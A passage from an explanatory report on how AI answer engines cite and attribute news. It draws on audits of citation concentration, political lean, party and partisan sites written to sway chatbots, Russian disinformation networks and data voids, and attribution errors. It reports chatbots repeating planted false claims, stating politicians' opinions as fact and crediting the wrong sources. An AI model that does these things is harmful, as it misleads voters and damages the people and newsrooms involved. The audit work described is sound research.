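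News readership was already concentrated before AI, so it is more informative to compare what AI systems cite with what people visit. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares citations by seven AI systems with estimated web traffic to news sites. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all percentage market shares. One outlet with 100% of the market scores 10,000, while four equal outlets score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the system. The increase was greatest in countries where traffic was spread most widely.

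The gap appears larger in the British figures. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, calculated the same index from Powell and Jung's results. All four tools scored far higher than any way of reaching online news in Britain in 2017, including search engines and social media. Nielsen warns that the two datasets aren't alike, because the older one mostly tracked real users while the newer one came from researchers' prompts.

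A high share of citations doesn't by itself show that AI has redirected attention. The BBC gets 41% of news citations on AI Overviews, but by Carragher's estimate it already gets 40% of web traffic to the British outlets in the dataset. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC in Powell and Jung's test, so their citations differ much more from readers' habits.

### Questions in other languages

In the Stanford audit by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots answered 88.9% to 91.3% of questions correctly for five of the BBC's regional services, but only 79.3% for the Hindi service. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Their searches often led to English pages, even though they could read Hindi well enough. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and a model that found the English figure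 answered 10%.

For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia slightly more often than any Hindi-language outlet. Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations, and *Aaj Tak*, the most-cited Hindi-language outlet, received 2.2%.

Other features of the test probably widened the gap. BBC Hindi runs more of the local stories that chatbots handle badly in every language. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) acknowledges may have tilted the results towards English. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in English, so there was no general penalty for languages other than English.

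The Media and Journalism Research Center asked ten assistants the same 20 questions about Hungary in Hungarian and in English for the Hungarian edition of its *AI Information Map*, published in August 2026. Hungary's Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the questions were in Hungarian and 3.7% when they were in English. In English, a handful of titles such as *Daily News Hungary* supplied 7.5%, about twice as much as all those newsrooms together. A foreign correspondent or investor who asks in English will therefore see very little of the reporting that Hungarians read.

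The project collected about 320,000 answers, using thousands of phrasings of each question, but the researchers calculated their percentages from 400 of them, one for each combination of assistant, question and language. The difference between English and Hungarian is large enough to be reliable even with a sample of this size. The rankings of individual assistants are much less reliable because they are based on only 40 answers each.

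Across all ten assistants, websites of European Union institutions were the most-cited source, with 4.7% of citations, followed by Reuters (3.7%), Wikipedia (2.7%) and the Hungarian news site Telex (2.4%). These shares are much smaller than the British ones, partly because they include every kind of source and partly because they average across ten assistants that cite different sources most often. For ChatGPT alone, EU institutions and Reuters supplied 31% of citations.

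EU institutions are also actors in Hungarian politics and are one side in several long disputes. They supplied 16.1% of all citations in answers about society, rights and the environment, which gave them a chance to describe those disputes in their own words. Political parties can benefit in the same way. In Hungarian-language answers about politics, 3.4% of citations went to the website of Tisza, the party that won the April 2026 election.

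AI summarizers can favor international outlets over local ones even in English-speaking countries. In Bernardone (2026), *How AI is reshaping Australian news*, the University of Sydney researcher Timothy Koskie reports that Microsoft's Copilot did so in Australia across 434 news summaries. Carragher's analysis indicates that AI systems are more likely to cite a country's state-controlled media when the prompt is in that country's language.

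### What a citation count measures

All these figures measure attention to outlets, which is only loosely related to attention to the people in the news. A citation audit would give two engines identical results if both linked to the same article about the council's budget, even if one quoted Moss's warning about the libraries and the other reported only the seven-to-four vote.

An actor can also reach the reader through an outlet that the answer engine doesn't link to. In the Stanford audit, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the questions about BBC stories correctly. The questions came with five answer options, and every model was less accurate without them, but Claude must still have found much of the same information elsewhere.

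Paywalls have a similar effect. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models about 140 Canadian articles with web search on. The answers covered 64% of paywalled stories and 70% of free ones, usually because another outlet had a free version. If a local reporter persuades Moss to give an interview and a larger site rewrites it, the answer may include Moss and link to the larger site. The count would then record no attention for the outlet that found the story.

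Citations come closest to measuring attention to an actor when the cited page is the actor's own, like the campaign sites that GPT cited. Even then, the engine may have used the page only to check a date.

### Do the citations lean left?

Yang found what the paper calls a pronounced liberal bias. Of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 14.5% went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. The shares were 23.6% and 1.2% for Perplexity's models, and 26.3% and 0.8% for Google's. Most citations went to outlets that Yang classified as center.

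The size of this lean depends on who rates the outlets. Yang's scores come from data on more than 1.5 million American Twitter users whose party registration is known. A site counts as left-leaning if the people who shared its links were mostly Democrats. By this standard, *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC all lean left, although the scores reflect their American audience rather than their political position in their own countries. Those three sites account for 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points for OpenAI's models.

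Another rating could also make the lean look bigger. Yang's scores put the AP in the center, but AllSides places it on the left. Using the AllSides rating for the AP alone would raise the left's share for OpenAI's models from 14.5% to 26.7%. Neither change affects the share of right-leaning outlets, which remain very rare.

To judge whether right-leaning outlets are cited too rarely, we would need to know how many suitable pages they publish. Most of the questions in the Arena weren't about politics, and the most-cited outlets included sites about gadgets and films, which conservative political sites may cover little. The models were also much more likely to cite outlets with good reliability ratings. If raters mark down right-leaning outlets more often, fairly or not, a system that looks for reliable sources will cite fewer of them.

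The search index may also contribute. Earlier audits that Yang reviews found a similar lean in ordinary search engines. In one, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News.

Differences in access can also look like political bias. In Powell and Jung's test, ChatGPT used the left-leaning *Guardian* in 58% of its answers. Among right-leaning outlets, it used the *Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Political lean alone wouldn't explain why ChatGPT cited GB News more often than the BBC, which blocks AI companies' crawlers. The *Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the paper also came first on Google's Gemini.

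The direction of the lean varies. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from an Icelandic service. Of the citations the researchers could match to a national survey of media use, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The service never cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster, although RÚV is the country's most widely used news source. The researchers call this result exploratory because it rests on 153 citations of nine outlets.

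The models may also contribute to the skew. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between real left, center and right articles about the same events. The models chose largely by the outlet's name rather than the article's content, and these preferences helped explain the left-leaning skew that earlier studies had reported. A model can therefore produce a left-leaning list of sources by favoring certain well-known outlets, without favoring left-wing arguments.

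Asking an assistant which outlets it trusts isn't enough to show how it chooses sources. In the Hungarian project, seven of the ten assistants warned readers about Index.hu, a news site that lost most of its journalists in 2020 in a dispute over its independence. Index.hu was still the tenth most-cited source. Comparing the pages available to the model with the ones it picked, as with Yahoo 100, would be more direct. If the search results already leaned left, replacing the model would do little to change the answers.

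Users' ratings probably won't correct a political lean in the sources an answer engine cites. In 1,534 comparisons from the Arena where both answers cited news, Yang found that people tended to choose the longer answer, but found no significant link between their choices and the political leaning or quality of the outlets cited.

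## Can political actors gain attention by publishing for AI systems?

Answer engines cite some pages run by the people and institutions in the news, such as the campaign sites that GPT relied on during the Senate races. This gives politicians a reason to write for AI systems. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini gave only basic facts about Lloyd and missed the campaign's focus on small businesses. After Lloyd posted a question-and-answer page on the campaign website, the chatbots connected the candidate's personal history to the campaign's small-business policies.

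This is only one before-and-after account, but it's believable because so little else on the web described Lloyd. A national party probably wouldn't benefit as much, since thousands of pages already discuss it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Japan.

### Eleven parties and 1,100 imaginary voters

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, questioned AI models from 2 to 8 February 2026, the last week of Japan's lower house election. They studied the part of the election in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate. In Japanese, they told each model to search the web, check the latest news and choose one of eleven parties for a voter. Each prompt included the voter's gender and region, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Of the 25 prompt versions, 24 also included the voter's most important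 issue and a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. The control version contained no opinion.

Miyazaki and Hall combined two genders, two types of area, eleven regions and 25 versions to make 1,100 synthetic voter profiles. They ran the full set through four models on seven days and a fifth on five days, for a total of 36,300 queries. The 36,300 profiles they report are the same 1,100 profiles repeated. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web.

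When the voter gave no opinion, the models chose the Japanese Communist Party between 0% and 7.3% of the time. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok chose the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini usually declined to choose. Left-leaning opinions changed the results substantially. The table shows the change from the control in the Communist Party's share, in percentage points.

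| Left-leaning opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Give up nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| Cooperate with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
| Cut the tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 0 |

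Averaged over all twelve issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the party's share by 29 to 60 points, depending on the model. Right-leaning opinions never raised it by more than six points. The effect appeared in all five models on nine issues, in only two models on China, and in none on the food tax or foreign workers.

Agreement on policy doesn't explain why the models recommended the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall compared the parties' manifestos and answers to a newspaper questionnaire, and found that whenever the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party did too, most often the Social Democrats. On China, the Social Democrats supported closer relations and the Communists chose "neither", yet GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists to most voters who wanted cooperation.

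### An open party newspaper

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could access. The Communist Party's daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* ("Red Flag Newspaper"), has a free website. Japan's major newspapers try to keep AI companies out with robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated programs called crawlers should not fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, and in 2025 the newspaper publishers' association called on AI companies to comply with it. The *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei* have also sued Perplexity for $14.9 million each.

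*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) argues that if publishers block crawlers while political parties allow them, AI systems will depend on sources "designed to persuade rather than to scrutinize". Hall wants publishers and AI companies to negotiate access. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, an AI developer that would benefit from such access, and says the writing is independent of that work.

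Some of the citations support this account. The Communist Party's site was the second most-cited site for GPT-5 Mini and for the web-only version of Grok, and the third most-cited for the other version of Grok. Party sites were the most-linked type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while national newspapers were the most-linked in 12.9%.

A shortage of independent journalism is a much weaker explanation for Grok's recommendations. Grok had the strongest tendency to recommend the Communists, yet national newspapers were the leading type of source in 48.0% of the web-only version's answers, and *Nikkei* was its most-cited site. If the shortage caused the pattern, Grok should have shown it least. Perhaps Grok saw only headlines and short extracts from the newspapers, but the study has no record of what each model read. Gemini's citations provide even less evidence, because it included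 links in only 0.1% of its answers.

This explanation also fits poorly with the two issues that showed no effect. The party's website was just as accessible to models answering a question about the food tax. The Communists wanted to cut or abolish that tax permanently, but so did five other parties, and the models recommended other parties to these voters.

### Can models tell a party paper from a newspaper?

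Miyazaki and Hall also tested whether models mistake party material for journalism. They gave four models the addresses of 30 web pages and asked them to label each one as news media or public relations. The list contained seven newspapers, six television networks, news pages from all eleven parties, and six decoys, including a university and a pop group. Each model labeled the list 100 times with web search and 100 times without it, and the order of the pages changed each time.

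The models almost always recognized the newspapers and broadcasters. They sometimes mislabeled party pages as "news," but in about two-thirds of the 44 combinations of eleven pages and four models, the model never made this mistake. With search off, only two combinations received the "news" label in more than half of the trials (52% and 91%). With search on, two did (56% and 95%). These results are less alarming than Hall's statement that the models "frequently classified" the Communist Party's site as independent journalism, or the similar claim in the paper's abstract.

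Calling *Akahata* news may not be a mistake. It runs signed editorials and news reports in the usual format, and Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that a model may be responding to these real features. The test also gave models only a list of web addresses. A model could label a party page correctly there and still rely on it too heavily in an answer, or label it wrongly and give it little weight.

### The same advice without a web search

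The most direct way to check the explanation is to turn web search off. If the pattern comes from what the models find online during the conversation, it should shrink or disappear. Miyazaki and Hall did this after the election, first with four of their original models and then, using 100 profiles per model, with the strongest models available in March 2026. This is how much a left-leaning opinion raised the Communist Party's share.

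| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

Search made almost no difference to these three models. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also favored the Communists when it could search, but refused to answer 96 times out of 100 when it couldn't. Among the original models, removing search left the effect steady or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but weakened it substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So live search probably contributed to the effect in those last two, but it can't be the main cause in the others.

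The paper's own supplement similarly describes the pattern as "a structural feature of these models", which is in tension with the abstract. Stanford APARC's summary, *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, goes further than the abstract, stating that the results "are driven by which sources models can access".

The open website could still have influenced the models through their training data. Developers collect training text from the web, and a free newspaper archive is easier to collect than a restricted one. In that case, *Akahata* would have influenced the models months or years before the election, and turning search off would not remove the effect. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to associate the Communists with opposition to constitutional change from encyclopedias and ordinary journalism, which often mention them in that role. The study can't separate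 these explanations. Removing the party's pages from the search results, or presenting the same articles under another party's name, would at least isolate the effect of search.

Miyazaki and Hall tested the effect of one source directly by comparing Grok with and without X as a source. Adding X lowered the Communists' share of recommendations by 1.0 percentage point and the Liberal Democrats' by 1.4. Reiwa, a small left-wing party, gained the most, at 1.9 points. These changes are tiny compared with the effect of a voter's opinion.

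Blocking crawlers seems to affect which outlets get links, as with the BBC in the British test. It is less effective at keeping the information out of answers, because chatbots can often find it at another outlet, as they did with paywalled stories in the Canadian audit. The risk is probably greatest when only one independent outlet covers a story and that outlet blocks crawlers, because a party's press release may then be the only account an answer engine can open.

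### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd call this kind of gap a *data void*. It is a search term with little reliable material about it, so whoever publishes on it dominates the results. They developed the idea for ordinary search engines, before answer engines existed. Some voids open when news breaks and people search for a place or a name that hardly anyone has written about. Others form when a group publishes pages using a new phrase before most people have heard it. Once a politician or broadcaster repeats the phrase, people search for it and find mainly that group's pages.

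Suppose an answer engine picks three pages at random from everything published about the council's library cuts, including one page from a councillor's campaign. The more pages others publish, the less likely the engine is to pick the campaign's page.

| Pages available | Chance that the engine reads the campaign's page |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 11 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |

Publishing in bulk raises the chance that an engine reads at least one campaign page. With ten campaign pages and ten independent articles, that chance rises to 89%. Real engines rank pages by relevance and apparent quality, so the true figures would differ, but a single page will usually matter most where few others exist.

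A candidate such as Lloyd faces a data void through no fault of their own, and filling it with accurate information helps voters. But a publisher who hides their identity or invents facts can also fill it.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

In the United States, political groups run websites that look like local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". Two appeared during Alaska's 2026 Senate race. American Independent Media ran *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, ran *The Alaska Navigator*. A reader could easily confuse *The Alaska Independent* with the *Juneau Independent*, an unconnected local news outlet that reported on both sites.

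NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite partisan lookalikes of news sites, and its analysts published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they collected 168 answers about the midterm elections from seven chatbots. At least one lookalike appeared in 81 of the answers (48.2%), and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a lookalike was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

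| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot's lead over Claude is only one answer. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok, 17 answers to seven, is more likely to reflect a real difference.

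The 48.2% rate can't be generalized to ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard's prompts involved twelve particular sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Chatbots are more likely to cite those sites when asked about subjects the sites cover than when a voter asks when the polls close. The choice of prompts matters less for the finding that chatbots almost never disclosed a site's politics, because that finding concerns what they did after citing a site.

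Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. That fits the arithmetic above, so the difference is poor evidence that chatbots prefer left-wing politics. Testing for such a preference would require comparing sites that published equally often on the same races.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone with the prompts could repeat the test. But the company chose both the sites and the prompts, and it counted citations without examining how the answers used the sites.

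### One man's voter guide

AI has made it cheap to publish in bulk, which used to require staff. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, writes that Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, his website about the American midterms, and designed it to influence chatbots' answers. In *Washington Post* tests quoted by Werdmuller, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests.

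This obscure website's rates are much higher than those of most well-known newspapers in the audits of news citations. The comparison isn't exact, since the *Post* counted answers and most of those audits count links. The *Post*'s questions were also about an election with thousands of minor contests, many of which get little press coverage, so a site with a page for each contest will face few competitors.

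The citation rates show that one person can become a frequently cited source on a national election without the reporters or reputation that a news organization needs. They don't show that the site's entries were false or slanted, or that the entries changed what the chatbots told voters. The change in Claude's behavior also shows that an audit can go out of date between two rounds of testing.

### Are Russian networks feeding chatbots or filling gaps?

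Governments have more money than any of these publishers, and some already run large networks of websites. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and adapt their material to rank well in searches, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

The best-known example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites that spreads pro-Russian falsehoods. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believes the network exists mainly to influence chatbots, not to persuade human readers directly. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated stories from another Russian-linked network, which had 167 sites posing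 as local news outlets, in a third of their responses.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of four chatbots. Only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the Pravda network, often with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when asked about something that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the references resulted from these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, and found little evidence that the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots.

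Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard starts with false claims that it knows are circulating, and words some of its prompts as a person trying to produce propaganda would. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it gives a higher rate than most users would experience. A small academic test can give too low a rate if it misses the subjects on which the network publishes most.

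The two explanations are also compatible. Pravda's operators may well be trying to feed chatbots and succeeding only on subjects nobody else has written about. The remedy depends on where the false claims come from. If the models learned them in training, better search results will remove only some of them. If they come from voids, a few reliable articles on the subject could displace them.

The way a question is asked also affects how often chatbots cite official state media. For *Talking Points* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the group attributed to the Russian state. The rate was roughly a tenth for neutral questions and a quarter for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. This suggests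 that the chatbots often searched for sources that supported the user's premise. Carragher found that the language of a question can matter too.

Citing state media can be appropriate. An answer about Russia's negotiating position may need to quote the Kremlin, and linking to its own statement is better than relying on someone else's paraphrase. Using the same link as independent evidence of what happened in a battle is much more troubling.

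New accusations are especially suited to data voids because, for the first few hours, hardly anyone except the accuser has written about them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt, a former head of the US government's center for tracking foreign influence operations, argues that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social media post could. The incident is good evidence that a planted accusation can get into AI answers during an election, but measuring the added credibility would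 take an experiment that showed people the same accusation in a chatbot answer and in a social media post.

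## Do claims keep their source and their doubts?

When an AI answer includes an accusation like the one against Talarico, it may name the accuser, leave the accuser out, or add the evidence against the charge. These differences affect who gets attention and what readers believe.

### One accusation, three sentences

Suppose that at the council meeting Hale also accuses Ortiz of charging a holiday to the city, but the city's expense records show no such payment. A summarizer could report this in three ways.

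| Sentence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hale said Ortiz charged a holiday to the city. | Gives Hale a platform and leaves readers unable to judge the accusation |
| Ortiz charged a holiday to the city. | Turns a contested claim into a fact and hides who made it |
| Hale said Ortiz charged a holiday to the city, but expense records show no such payment. | Names Hale and gives readers the evidence against the accusation |

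The first sentence is accurate because Hale did say it. This form helps people who want attention, because a reporter can print their words without checking whether they are true. The second gives Hale no publicity but does more harm to Ortiz. The third avoids both problems, but it still spreads the accusation to people who hadn't heard it.

Removing the last seven words of the third sentence produces the first, and removing "Hale said" as well produces the second. Both cuts leave a fluent sentence, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing. Attribution by name, one of the salience measures used earlier, wouldn't detect the loss of the evidence either, because the first and third versions both name Hale.

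A summary can also give a claim the wrong source. The *Gazette* only quoted Hale, but the wording "According to the *Gazette*, Ortiz charged a holiday to the city" makes the newspaper look like the accuser, and readers may trust a newspaper more than a political rival.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries showed how harmful this kind of error can be. In late 2024, Apple began using AI to condense the alerts that apps send to its newer phones. When an app sent several alerts, the software merged them into a line or two beside the app's icon. In December, a summary under the BBC's name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was charged with murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody, and the BBC had not reported that he had shot himself.

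The BBC complained, but more errors followed. In January 2025, a summary of a BBC alert stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only reached the final. Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were AI summaries. Later that month, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized the remaining summaries. It brought summaries back for news apps in September 2025 with iOS 26, as an optional feature with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

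Nobody has published how many of Apple's news summaries were wrong, so these cases don't give an error rate, but they show why publishers care about attribution. In a British survey that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### What 271 journalists found

The BBC had also tested how four answer engines handled its journalism and found significant issues in 51% of their answers. The EBU study, which the BBC led, extended this test to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the researchers did not choose them to provoke mistakes.

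A group of 271 journalists reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called an issue significant if it made a material difference, for example if an error could mislead the reader. The table gives the results for the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% | 26% to 67% |
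| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Opinions wrongly added under the broadcaster's name | 6% | 2% to 15% |

The last column compares broadcasters, each of which rated only about 120 answers per language. Some of the variation probably comes from journalists applying the scale differently.

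Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Most of its problems involved sourcing, and the test may have made them worse because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited organizations in ways that were wrong or impossible to verify, often with a phrase such as "according to CBC News" and no link to CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its material. The same questions might produce fewer of these false credits if they didn't name a broadcaster.

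The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But they published many of the faulty answers along with the correct information, so outsiders can judge those examples.

These figures describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-4o. Current rates may well be lower, since the share of BBC-rated answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and its second about six months later. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026.

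### When an opinion loses its owner

The study's closest measure of how often "X said Y" becomes "Y" is its 6% figure for opinion presented as fact. That figure excludes cases the journalists considered minor. Including them raises the share to about 24%, based on the counts in the report's appendix.

Some of the examples closely match the second sentence about Ortiz. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim it took from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as established fact, although several economists had rejected it. In both cases, Copilot presented a politician's argument as fact without identifying the politician as its source.

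Other answers attributed claims to the broadcaster that had reported them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics because SVT had reported the criticism, making it look as if SVT had taken a side in the dispute.

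Direct quotes are supposed to repeat a source's words exactly, but 12% of the 1,053 answers that included one had significant problems with it. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotes from the trade union and the city council that did not appear in the sources it cited, and altered a third quote from the union's leader. ChatGPT attributed a genuine quote from Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the source named the minister. A mistake like that can move attention from a less famous actor to a more famous one, but the study includes no count of how often errors went in that direction.

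The assistants also left out doubts and qualifications. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a forecasting model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the US Geological Survey had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024. The researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The omission made it look as if climate change had intensified only a small minority of the events studied, when it had intensified most of them.

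Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% to 13% for the others. SVT's journalists thought this was probably because its answers were the shortest. One answer cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them.

### Why 45% and 82.8% can both be right

The EBU's 45% is a share of answers, while the 82.8% in Xia and colleagues' browser audit is a share of sentences, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each sentence in a ten-sentence summary had an 82.8% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 85% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower.

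An error rate for answers can also be converted into one for sentences. If 45% of ten-sentence answers had one bad sentence each and the rest had none, 95.5% of all sentences would be fine.

Answer engines also have the harder task, but even they can look accurate when accuracy is measured by individual claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

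The two studies also used different standards and raters. The EBU's journalists could mark an answer down for missing context or a missing link. Xia and colleagues checked sentences only against the article, and examined just a small sample by hand. "Hale said Ortiz charged a holiday to the city" would pass a sentence check if the article contained Hale's accusation, but a journalist who knew about the expense records would probably object to it. Neither percentage can therefore substitute for the other, and a summary can score well on sentence accuracy even if it leaves out a doubt.

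### Newsrooms lose their names too

An AI answer may name the speaker but not the newsroom that did the reporting. Bridgman and Owen also measured this in their Canadian audit comparing paywalled and free stories, which they ran at McGill University in February 2026. In the default test, the question gave only the topic and didn't ask for sources. A language model then compared each answer with the original article to see whether it covered the article's distinctive reporting or just the general subject.

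The answers covered at least some of the distinctive reporting 66% of the time, usually as a partial paraphrase. They linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of cases but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. Depending on the model, between 1% and 16% of answers named the outlet that had published the article.

| Model | Covered distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when the question named it and asked for sources |
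|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |

A chatbot that often links to news sources may still rarely name them. Gemini linked to Canadian news most often but named a Canadian source in only 2% of its default answers, while ChatGPT linked least often and named one in 54%. Few people regularly click links in chatbot answers, so a name in the text probably helps an outlet's reputation more than a link does, but only a link can bring it visitors.

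Bridgman and Owen conclude from the last column that models can name their sources and that companies have chosen not to make this the default. Models probably can name their sources, but the column is weak evidence for it. The questions already contained the outlet's name, as in "Can you tell me about the *Toronto Star*'s recent reporting", so a model could score well by repeating it. The 28% is also not comparable with the figures of 74% to 97%, because it counts any Canadian source and they count the particular outlet. The range of 1% to 16% is a better baseline.

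AI summarizers can also credit the wrong newsroom. In a small check, the consumer version of Claude found facts from the *Toronto Star*'s reporting on a cancelled apartment project but credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free publication that had covered the same story. Readers would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because *Toronto Life* did publish the facts.

Without web search, the models almost never gave a source. Bridgman and Owen asked about 2,267 Canadian news stories. When a story predated a model's training cutoff, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the event, but 92% of those answers had no attribution, not even a vague reference to "Canadian media". Telling models to name an outlet might not help, because training doesn't leave them with a reliable record of which article a fact came from. They might name a likely newspaper that wasn't the source.

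### How often do chatbots repeat false claims?

NewsGuard has the longest series of figures on this. It presents each false claim to major chatbots as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

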